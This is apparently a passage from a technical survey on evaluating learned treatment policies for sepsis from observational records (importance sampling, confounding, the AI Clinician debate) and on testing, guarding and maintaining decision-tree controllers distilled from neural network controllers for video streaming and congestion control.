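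## Judging a treatment tree without trying it on patients

Matsson and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to estimate survival rates for their sepsis policies, including the implausible 99% for random doses. This method estimates how patients would fare under a new policy from the records of patients whose doctors chose treatments themselves. Until a trial is possible, there is little other evidence about how well a treatment tree works, so it matters how the method can produce a number like 99%.

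### Letting a few patients stand in for the rest

The basic method, importance sampling, finds patients whose doctors did what the tree recommends and counts them more heavily. Suppose 100 similar patients reach a leaf that always recommends fluids. Doctors gave fluids to 25 of them, and 20 of those survived. Each of the 25 counts as four patients and the other 75 count as zero, so the estimated survival is 4 × 20 / 100, or 80%.

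When a patient has several decisions, the weights multiply. Patient $n$, who received treatment $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at each of $T_n$ steps, gets the weight

$$w_n = \prod_{t=1}^{T_n} \frac{\pi_{\text{tree}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The top of each fraction is the probability that the tree would choose the treatment the patient actually got, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. An ordinary tree picks one action per leaf, so the top is always 1 or 0, and a single disagreement reduces the patient's weight to zero. With $G_n$ for the patient's return and $N$ for the number of patients, the estimates from ordinary and weighted importance sampling are

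$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n G_n \qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_n w_n G_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

The ordinary estimate is right on average but can be absurd for any one set of records. If 30 of the 100 patients had got fluids by chance and 27 of them had survived, the estimated survival rate would be 108%. The weighted estimate divides by the total weight, which gives 27/30, or 90%. It always stays within the range of real outcomes, but it is biased when few patients match. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tried both kinds on sepsis records, scoring survival as 100 and death as −100. The ordinary estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude, which the researchers took as a reason to distrust the weighted ones too.

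Another approach is to train a model on the records to predict the return under the new policy. This needs no weights, but the model has to extrapolate wherever doctors rarely did what the policy recommends. In the same study, such a model estimated a learned policy's return at about 70. With the study's discount and an average stay of 13 steps, a return of 50 already means that every patient survives, so 70 would also require patients to leave intensive care in about half the time.

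A doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the matching patients to correct it. In the form given by Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in the position paper *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, the estimate for one patient from step $t$ onwards is

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

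Here $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ are the model's predictions, $\rho_t$ is the fraction from the weight formula for that one decision, and the calculation runs backwards from the last step. If the model predicts 70% survival in the fluids example, correcting this with data from the matching patients gives 80% in the original case and 94% in the case where ordinary importance sampling gave 108%. The method gets its name because the estimate is right on average if either the model or the doctors' probabilities are right, though this isn't guaranteed if both are wrong.

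### Sixty patients out of ten thousand

Suppose a tree agrees with doctors on 60% of decisions and each patient has ten decisions. If the agreements are independent, the chance of agreeing on all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Out of 10,000 records, only about 60 match the tree on every decision, and the estimate of the tree's death rate depends only on these records. If about 21% of patients die, as in Gottesman and colleagues' data, about 13 of those 60 die. The margin of error on the death rate is then about ten percentage points either way, which is larger than any improvement better dosing is likely to bring.

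Unequal weights reduce the evidence further. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients would give an estimate of similar precision:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

Sixty patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 60. If one patient has a weight of 50 and the others have 1, the effective sample size falls to 4.6. Patients get large weights when their doctors did something unusual that the tree also recommends.

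*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) evaluated a sepsis policy based on a language model, and *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated anti-clotting drugs in a stroke registry. The table compares them with two policies from the 2018 study and the low blood pressure policies that Zhang and colleagues limited to 19 regions.

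| Policy | Patients | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues, learned policy | 3,855 | 25 |
| Gottesman and colleagues, doctors' most common action | 3,855 | 167 |
| Lee et al., language-model policy | 500 | 1.9 |
| *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, learned policy | 44,894 | 93.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, three learned policies | 1,000 | 705 to 785 |

Gottesman and colleagues counted the patients with a weight above zero, so the formula would give even lower figures for their policies. Their 25 matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps against 13 for all patients, because a short stay leaves the clinicians and the policy fewer chances to disagree. An estimate based on these patients is weak evidence of how a policy would work for someone who spends a week in intensive care.

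Researchers can make more records count. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) softens a fixed policy by mixing in a small share $\varepsilon$ of the doctors' own behaviour. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, each disagreement multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of zero. The estimate then describes a policy that follows the recommendation 90% of the time and copies doctors otherwise. Others cap the largest fractions. Lee et al. set a cap that affected 47% of the decisions under their policy, but the effective sample size was still below two. They instead based their main results on a trained model of returns, which uses every record but must extrapolate.

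### When doing nothing scores best

The best-known target of these criticisms is the AI Clinician. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues calculated 500 policies, each from a new grouping of patients into 750 states, and chose the one with the highest estimated value.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 repetitions in the published results, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. The weighting scores a policy only on patients whose treatment matched it. For this policy, those are the patients who received neither treatment, and doctors left them untreated because they were less ill. Jeter and colleagues argued that a learned policy could also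 raise its score by differing from the doctors in the hardest cases, so that those deaths are not counted.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accepted this explanation for the no-drug policy but not for their own policy, the AI Clinician. They replied that the same bias would have led the AI Clinician to recommend mostly no drugs, whereas it recommends vasopressors for more patients than doctors do. This shows that the two policies differ, but not that the patients who match the AI Clinician are typical, and the short stays in the 2018 study give a reason to doubt that they are. Three of the AI Clinician's five authors also wrote that study.

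Luo and colleagues ran a much larger test. They compared ten policies, including random doses and always giving the maximum dose, on nine measures, 13 patient groups and three rewards. With five runs of each combination, this made 17,550 evaluations. One reward subtracts points at each step for abnormal vital signs and another point for death, so the best possible score is zero.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
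|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual return | −4.39 | −4.39 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Always the maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Copy of the doctors (neural network) | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

Random doses score higher than the doctors' doses on the weighted estimate. Giving every patient the maximum dose of both drugs scores close to perfect on the doubly robust estimate. Luo and colleagues attribute this to errors in both of the models the doubly robust estimate uses, and call it "dual 'unrobust'". They also found that the model of the doctors' behaviour makes its largest errors where it predicts small probabilities, which produce the largest weights. Calibrating those probabilities, a standard correction, made the extreme weights larger.

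They still see promise in these methods. Conservative Q-learning, which avoids treatments that are rare in the records, did better than the policy that copies doctors on almost every measure for one group of patients who were recovering quickly. They mainly advise including naive policies in every comparison, because an estimate that ranks random doses above doctors' choices isn't good evidence for a learned policy either. In *EpiCare*, a simulated-care benchmark, researchers can also check each estimate against the policy's true value.

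### Sicker patients get more treatment

Even a perfect match between patients and policy would not remove confounding, which occurs when something affects both the treatment a patient gets and the outcome. In an invented example, a leaf contains 200 patients. Their doctors could see at the bedside who looked very ill, but the records don't include this.

| | Vasopressor | No vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
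| Looked very ill | 36 of 80 died (45%) | 12 of 20 died (60%) |
| Looked stable | 2 of 20 died (10%) | 10 of 80 died (12.5%) |
| All patients in the leaf | 38 of 100 died | 22 of 100 died |

The drug helped both groups, but anyone with only the records sees the bottom row, where it appears to kill 16 people in every 100. A tree that picks the treatment with the best average outcome in each leaf would withhold the drug, and importance sampling would give that tree a good score because the weights depend only on the recorded data.

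Gottesman and colleagues similarly found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an option that doctors had hardly ever tried. In another test, the algorithm could choose only whether to intubate, and it recommended intubation for far more patients than doctors did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only treatment available to it. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its choices.

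Covariate balance is a partial check on the weights. If they are right, patients who got different treatments should have similar recorded measurements after weighting. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this check to the sepsis data and 25 dose combinations that most of this research uses. On held-out patients, weighting improved the balance for only the first two of up to 18 steps. With the choice reduced to five fluid doses, it improved the balance for four steps.

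Spear and colleagues also showed that two popular remedies can hide the problem. When they capped the weights or divided them by their total, the balance appeared to improve over the whole stay. But after many steps these adjustments make all the weights nearly equal, so the check compares the raw records with themselves. They conclude that either the existing studies run a high risk of bias or the check is too noisy for such long treatments. Even passing the check would not prove safety, because it is a necessary condition but not a sufficient one.

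The stroke study tried to remove confounding from the reward. With the original reward, its doubly robust and model-based estimates differed by 0.055, above the study's limit of 0.02. With the adjusted reward, they differed by 0.007. A large gap is a useful warning sign, though two estimates from the same records can also agree because they share an error.

Building a simulator from the records doesn't avoid the problem. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) built one in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, partly because they distrusted importance sampling with so few matching patients. They report a recovery rate more than 3% above the doctors'. But their simulated patients move between states as often as the real patients did, so if untreated patients recovered more often because they were less ill, untreated simulated patients will also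 recover more often. Ali and colleagues found this fault in their hotel cooling simulator.

Komorowski and colleagues checked their model by generating 2.5 million virtual patient histories. The model predicted that 22.47% of patients would die, against 22.5% in reality. But the virtual patients received the doctors' treatments, so the match doesn't test the model's predictions for other treatments.

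### Rewards, time steps and dose bins

Some traps come from choices researchers make before learning starts. The AI Clinician's reward came only at the end, as 100 points for survival or −100 for death, so a single outcome was used to score up to 18 decisions. Jeter and colleagues objected that a policy trained this way can't learn the link between vasopressors and blood pressure. They built their own version from 5,366 patients, and its policy advised no treatment for one patient while their blood pressure stayed below the recommended 65 mmHg for hours.

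Komorowski and colleagues answered that a single case proves little, particularly from a different model trained only on patients who had received both drugs. They defended the reward by noting that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term readings sometimes lower long-term survival. The patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, and the researchers suggested that something outside the data explained this. That is a fair defence of the policy, but a factor missing from the data that affects treatment is also an example of confounding.

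Which method looks best depends on the reward. In the position paper, the deep Q-network won most often with the vital-signs reward and conservative Q-learning with the survival reward. With a third reward, based on organ failure, the policy that imitates the doctors won more often than any learned policy. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call reward design the bottleneck in this field and argue that researchers should publish and test it as work in its own right.

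Choosing the length of a time step creates a different difficulty. Within one four-hour step, a patient's blood pressure can drop and then recover after a vasopressor. The summary of that step may show normal pressure and a vasopressor dose, so a policy could learn to give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours is coarse, and Böck and colleagues used one hour. But shorter steps mean more decisions on which the tree and the doctors must agree. Over 72 hourly steps, even 90% agreement at each step would leave only about five in 10,000 records that match throughout.

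Dose bins helped to produce some of the most persuasive plots in this research. These plots show deaths against the gap between the doctors' doses and the policy's, and they have a U shape. Raghu and colleagues gave this kind of evidence for their network. Gottesman and colleagues got the same shape for two policies that nobody would recommend, random doses and no treatment at all. For vasopressors, the curves for the learned policy and these two were indistinguishable.

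Each of the four dose levels covers a quarter of the doses given. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so every recommendation below the top level is close to zero on the scale of the plot. The difference between the doctor's dose and the recommended one is then almost equal to the doctor's dose, and patients who receive large doses die more often because they are sicker.

Komorowski and colleagues pointed out another flaw in their own version of the plot, which averaged the differences over a whole stay. If a patient got a litre more fluid than the policy recommended and later a litre less, the treatment counted as matching the policy exactly. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still reported lower mortality where doctors and policy nearly agreed.

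### What a leaf can show

One advantage of a tree is that its leaves divide patients into groups a person can inspect. For each leaf, researchers can count how many patients reached it, how many received the recommended treatment, and how they fared. If 400 patients reached a leaf and only six received the treatment it recommends, that is too few to support the recommendation. Researchers can then withdraw it and leave the choice to the patients' doctors.

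Withdrawing leaves also improves the estimate for the whole tree. Where the tree gives no advice, the policy is whatever doctors do, so every record matches it there. If the tree in the earlier example advised on only two of the ten decisions, 0.6², or 36%, of the records would match, and the estimate would use 3,600 patients instead of 60. This is how Zhang and colleagues kept more than 70% of their sample. However, a tree that seldom gives advice has fewer chances to help.

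Counting how many patients received the recommended treatment does not require a tree. Komorowski and colleagues grouped patients into 750 clusters, or states, and reported that in 513 of them, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had. But clusters are harder to read than leaves, and they can be unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters several times from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed on only 26% of treatments. Researchers could refit a tree on resampled patients to see whether its leaves change as much.

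Having many patients in every leaf doesn't guarantee a sound estimate for the whole policy, because a patient's treatment has to match the tree's choice at every step. A readable policy can also rest on a confounded estimate. In the invented vasopressor leaf, 100 patients received each option, enough to pass any test of support, and the rule to withhold the drug is clear, but the estimate behind it is still confounded.

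A small tree can add confounding of its own. Matsson and colleagues assume that only habit separates doctors' choices within a leaf, which also requires the tree to be deep enough. A tree short enough to read may put patients in the same leaf whom doctors treated differently because of their lactate or age. Researchers evaluating such a tree can reduce this problem by estimating the doctors' treatment probabilities with a more detailed model, which doesn't have to be readable.

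Doctors who read the tree may catch a senseless rule, like the advice in Zhang and colleagues' table not to treat the sickest patients, but they are much less likely to catch a plausible rule that is wrong.

### Before a tree may advise a doctor

Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, far from ready for use as a medical device, and said it needed testing with real-time data in clinical trials. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of this kind and also called for validation in real clinical settings. It did not grade the studies' quality because no reporting standards for such work existed.

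In 2020, trialists published the SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI guidelines, which list what the protocols and reports of trials involving AI should include, such as the software version, how the software gets its inputs, how staff use its output and what errors it makes. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the small early studies in which clinicians first use a system with real patients. For work on past records, Spear and colleagues recommend target trial emulation, in which researchers write down the trial they would like to run, including who could join and when treatment would start, and then imitate it as closely as the records allow.

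In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must be for health professionals, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A short tree can meet that condition more easily than a neural network. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals, so a tree that takes its readings straight from a bedside monitor might not qualify. The European Union's medical device regulation of 2017 has no equivalent exemption for software a doctor can check. It puts software that guides treatment in the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death, as a wrong vasopressor dose could.

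A recommendation that can be reviewed may still rest on an unsound estimate, and only random assignment reliably removes confounding. A randomized trial would need about 12,500 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 21% to 19%. Testing one or two well-supported leaves would be more practical than testing a whole tree. Gottesman and colleagues likewise think current methods are best used to suggest small changes to existing treatment that deserve further study.

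## Testing a tree before release and guarding it in service

Engineers who run a video player or a network can try the tree and see what happens, but hospital researchers can't. The table lists the checks in order, from simulation to live use.

| Check | Sign of failure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on states the tree itself visits | Agreement with the teacher is far lower than on held-out recordings | Have the teacher label those states and refit |
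| Return against the teacher and a simple rule | The rule scores about as well as the tree | Use the rule |
| Worst tenth of cases | The average is fine, but the worst cases are worse than the rule's | Find the leaves responsible, add examples there or a guard |
| Conditions outside the training data | The rule overtakes the tree | Train the teacher on wider conditions, or restrict where the tree runs |
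| Shadow running | Odd inputs, or choices nobody can explain | Fix the inputs and replay those choices in simulation |
| Small live share | Results are worse than under the old controller | Switch back |
| Fallback rule | It takes over too late, or so often that the tree hardly runs | Move the threshold |

Most of the evidence behind these checks comes from neural controllers, not the trees distilled from them. A neural controller's faults are a good guide to what to test in its tree, but the tree can have different faults. PiTree's copy of Pensieve worked adequately on the Puffer connections where Pensieve's performance collapsed.

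### Fidelity, and a rule to beat

Researchers usually measure a tree's fidelity to its teacher on recorded data. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, for example, uses 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. Recordings can miss states that only the tree reaches, so engineers can also run the tree in simulation and have the teacher label the states it visits, as in DAgger. A large drop in agreement on these states is a warning, but engineers can only tell whether it matters by measuring the tree's return.

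A tree that matches or beats its teacher may have had a weak teacher. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* suggests that overfitting is why its LunarLander teacher did so much worse than the tree. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that their power-grid teacher might outperform the tree if it were trained longer or used a different kind of network. The tree therefore also has to beat a rule that needed no training.

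That comparison is most useful on unfamiliar networks, as He and Liu (2026) show with bitrate controllers in *ReForge*. They trained three neural controllers on five sets of recorded connections and tested them on four others. The table gives the average QoE per chunk.

| Controller | Familiar connections | 4G | 5G | Wi-Fi | Norway 3G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (neural) | 1.58 | 2.29 | 1.18 | 1.77 | −0.47 |
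| Merina (neural) | 1.57 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 1.62 | −0.22 |
| PaMoE (neural) | 1.57 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 1.14 | −0.13 |
| RobustMPC | 1.37 | 2.77 | 3.81 | 2.16 | −0.59 |
| FDASH (hand-written) | 1.34 | −3.82 | 4.03 | −13.48 | −4.98 |
| Throughput rule | 0.96 | 2.68 | 3.91 | 1.94 | −0.91 |

On familiar connections, the neural controllers performed almost identically, and all were clearly ahead of the other controllers. On the four new networks, a neural controller did best only on Norway 3G. Two of the five familiar data sets came from Puffer, where Pensieve had failed in Jia and colleagues' tests after training on other data, so what the training data cover seems to matter more than how the neural network is designed.

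FDASH, a hand-written rule, was the best controller on 5G and by far the worst on Wi-Fi. Being hand-written doesn't make a rule safe, so engineers should put the fallback rule through the same tests as the tree.

### The worst tenth, and a search for worse

Suppose a tree scores 1.2 in 900 test sessions and −1.5 in another 100, while a simple rule scores 1.0 and −0.2. The tree has the higher average, 0.93 against 0.88, but gives one viewer in ten a very poor session. Averaging the lowest-scoring tenth of each controller's sessions reveals this.

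Recorded connections may contain few of the conditions that hurt a particular controller, so engineers can also search for them. The search has to ignore hopeless cases, because every controller fails on a dead link. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, present a system, ReGuard, that looks for scenarios with high regret:

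$$R(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi'; e) - J(\pi; e)$$

Here $J(\pi; e)$ is the return of the controller $\pi$ in scenario $e$, and $\Pi$ is a set of reference controllers. On a dead link both returns are low, so the regret is small. A separate reinforcement learning program varies the bandwidth, loss and delay, within limits that the operator sets, to maximize the regret.

In the scenarios ReGuard found, the neural congestion controller Sage did 63.8% worse than the best of three hand-written rules, compared with 1.7% worse on normal traffic. When the link's capacity fell from 150 to 5 Mbps in one scenario, Sage took more than nine seconds to get back to half its earlier sending window, while the hand-written rule BBR took 50 milliseconds. Park, a neural controller that assigns jobs to servers, did 43.5% worse than its reference, compared with 0.3% worse normally. It sent small jobs to slow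 servers while fast ones stood idle.

The result for Pensieve is harder to interpret. Its reference planner is given the bandwidth for the next few chunks in advance, so part of the regret is a loss that no real player could avoid. ReGuard also lowered the bandwidth to as little as 0.001 Mbps. At that speed, even the lowest-quality chunk takes 20 minutes to download, and viewers would have left long before it finished. Whether such a search finds useful faults depends largely on the limits the operator sets for it.

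All three controllers are neural networks. The search only needs to run a controller, so engineers could use it on a tree without modification, and they should test the tree itself. Hè and colleagues argue that trees are least faithful in the rare conditions where the worst failures occur, though they tested no trees.

### Learned congestion controllers under stress

The results of two recent studies seem to conflict on how well learned congestion controllers handle difficult networks. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* analysed 6,270 flows over 404 hours on emulated networks. In one experiment, the bandwidth and the round-trip time without queueing changed at random every ten seconds, between 1 and 100 Mbps and between 20 and 200 milliseconds respectively. The hand-written rule Cubic did best. The neural controller Astraea achieved less than half of the possible goodput,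 and Sage achieved the least.

Astraea and Orca, both neural controllers, use the shortest round-trip time they have measured as the delay of an empty network. When the path gets longer, they slow down as if a queue had caused the extra delay. RL-CC learned from a similar ratio of current delay to empty-network delay, so trees like RL-CC's need a test in which the path changes.

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, reach the opposite ranking. They trained a reinforcement learning adversary to choose the link's bandwidth so that a given controller would waste as much of it as possible. Without restrictions, the adversary flipped between 1 and 96 Mbps from one step to the next. They therefore capped the average change per step at 48 Mbps, which is still half the range. They also required the queueing delay to stay at or above its normal level, because a controller can always shorten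 the queue by sending less. They then tested each controller on its own worst trace and on the worst traces found for the others. The table gives the share of the link's capacity that each controller used.

| Controller | Random bandwidth | Worst trace | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (neural) | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12.1 |
| Canopy (neural) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7.0 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 75.7% | 18.8 |
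| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 16.7 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18.4 |
| LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | 29.6 |

The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues kept the link's delay at 10 milliseconds and varied only its bandwidth, so their tests didn't include the change that defeated the neural controllers in the other study. Canopy also had the longest queueing delay on every trace, so it probably kept the link busy partly by keeping more packets waiting. LP's designers meant it to give way to other traffic, which accounts for some of its loss.

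Measurement errors are another condition to test. In *C3*, the paper that introduced Canopy, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) added random errors of up to 5% to the delay that Orca observed on one constructed trace, and Orca left much of the link idle. In the CCLab tests, an adversary that could shift Orca's estimate of the shortest round trip by 5% reduced Orca's performance by less than one percentage point on average over 14 traces. A tree may be more sensitive to noise than either result suggests, because a tiny error near a cut-off can send an input to a different leaf. Engineers can add 5% noise to recorded inputs and count how often the tree's action changes.

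Canopy's training also uses a formal check. The checker takes a range of inputs, such as every state with a long queue, calculates a range that is sure to contain the neural network's outputs, and measures how far that range is from the permitted one. The calculated range can be wider than the true one, but a program can do the same check exactly on a tree of plain splits, one leaf at a time, as An and colleagues did for heating.

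A test with a single flow can miss harm to other traffic. On a link with a small buffer, one Orca flow took nearly 100 times as much bandwidth as the average competing Cubic flow. No one has run this kind of fairness test on Sharan and colleagues' formula trees.

### Shadow running and a small live share

Shadow running, which Ali and colleagues used for hotel cooling, catches faults that simulation misses. If a sensor reports Fahrenheit to a tree with cut-offs in Celsius, every room in the log will fall in the hottest leaves. Shadow running can't measure the tree's return, however, because the old controller still determines which states occur.

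Measuring return requires running the tree on a small, randomly assigned share of live sessions, say 1%, and comparing the results with those of the other sessions over the same days. The engineers should decide in advance what result would send everyone back to the old controller. Small differences take many sessions to detect. In He and Liu's simulator, one controller's average score over 8,192 sessions still varied by 0.026 depending on the random seed. Reducing that variation to 0.01 would take about 55,000 sessions. Facebook ran ABRL's formula on more than 30 million.

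For congestion control, engineers should assign whole links or clusters to the tree instead of individual flows. If 1% of flows run an aggressive tree, they may look excellent only because they take bandwidth from the other 99%.

### Handing over to a simpler rule

The usual way to guard an untrusted controller is to pair it with a simple, verified fallback and a monitor that switches to the fallback when the system nears the edge of safe operation. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a paper on radio networks, points out that engineers don't have to verify the learned controller. They verify only the fallback and the switching condition, both of which are small. The monitor still depends on accurate measurements.

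Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a guard of this kind for Pensieve, with a buffer rule as the fallback. They compared three warning signs:

- The recent throughput looks unlike the training data.
- Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different starting weights, disagree about the bitrate.
- Five estimates of the future return disagree.

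For the first, they summarised the last ten throughput measurements by their mean and spread, and switched to the buffer rule after three unusual results in a row. If the threshold is too sensitive, the system switches even on connections where Pensieve does better, and if it is too lax, the system keeps using Pensieve when it is failing. Their early results favoured having a guard, but performance depended heavily on which warning sign they used.

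The first sign would work unchanged for a tree, and it is needed because the outermost leaves have no outer bounds, so a tree responds to an absurd reading with an ordinary-looking action. A version that uses fewer computing resources stores the lowest and highest value of each input that reached each leaf in training, and calls the fallback when a reading is outside the range for its leaf. For a tree with 200 leaves and 25 inputs, this takes about 20 kilobytes.

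ReGuard corrects individual decisions and leaves the controller's other decisions unchanged. It compares the controller with the reference that did better in the same scenario, marks the states where the controller made mistakes, and learns short rules that make it act less or more aggressively in those states. One rule for Pensieve keeps the bitrate below 750 kbps when the buffer and an earlier throughput reading are both in their lowest tenth, a recent download was among the slowest 5%, and the next chunk is large.

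After one round, the rules had removed 85% of the worst-case gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park, and they slightly improved results on normal traffic. Retraining the networks on the difficult scenarios worsened results on normal traffic, with a gap about 15 times larger for Sage. An engineer could add a rule like Pensieve's to a tree as four extra splits above the root, where anyone reading the tree would see it.

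### Keeping the tree up to date

When conditions change, engineers retrain the teacher and fit a new tree, which may look nothing like the old one. If two inputs are almost equally good for the first split, a few new examples can change which one is chosen, and every split below then changes too. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), an introduction for physicists, notes that with enough data such trees perform equally well even though their structures differ drastically. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) shows how to measure the distance between two trees and how to train trees that change less.

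When the tree's shape changes, engineers still have to learn it again, and they lose their hand edits along with the branches they edited. They can preserve an edit by keeping it outside the tree as a guard rule or by turning it into training examples, as Meng and colleagues did for the neglected bitrates. Either way, they should save the situation that prompted the edit as a permanent test. Edits need testing as much as new trees do, since a sensible-looking change by Jia and colleagues lowered the score on both networks.

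Two versions of a tree can have different splits and still make the same decisions, so comparing them by eye is nearly useless. A program can compare their decisions by pairing every leaf of the old tree with every leaf of the new one, keeping the pairs whose input regions overlap, and listing those with different actions. Two trees with 200 leaves each produce only 40,000 pairs. Recorded traffic then shows how often each difference would change a decision.

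The best evidence on upkeep comes from ReForge, which leaves five bitrate controllers unchanged and revises only the short set of rules that picks one of them for each chunk. Whenever a new network arrives, a revision must raise the average QoE in simulation by at least 0.01 over all the networks served so far, and leave no network more than 0.01 below its best earlier score. The old and new versions play identical sessions with the same delays, so most of the random variation cancels out.

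He and Liu compared several ways of producing revisions as four new networks arrived one at a time. RobustMPC alone would have scored 1.66.

| What revises the choice of controller | Revisions accepted | Final average QoE |
|---|---|---|
| Language model rewriting the rules | 12 of 40 | 1.79 |
| Random changes to the rules, best kept | 7 of 32 | 1.77 |
| Decision tree refitted from scratch | 3 of 27 | 1.63 |
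| Neural network retrained | 0 of 24 | 1.50 |

Each refit of the tree also changed its choices on networks it already handled well, and 23 of its 24 rejected versions failed for that reason. A distilled tree has the same weakness, although the tree in this study chose among controllers instead of copying a neural policy. The neural network failed in the same way, and its score on familiar connections fell from 1.55 to 1.44 when the researchers released its new versions without the test. The methods that changed only a few rules did better.

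The test requires each link's speed at every moment, which a simulator provides but a real service would have to estimate from its download logs. No known report follows a distilled control tree through repeated retraining in live service.

*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) avoids refitting. Its teacher is a language model that supervises a system and chooses how to recover from problems. The tree starts with broad rules and uses one only after the teacher has confirmed it in more than one episode. Situations not covered by such a rule go to the teacher. If the teacher contradicts a rule, the tree splits that rule and leaves the others unchanged. This would preserve most hand edits, but the teacher has to stay available. A building controller can wait for the teacher's answer, but a network card that must decide within two microseconds would need a fallback rule.
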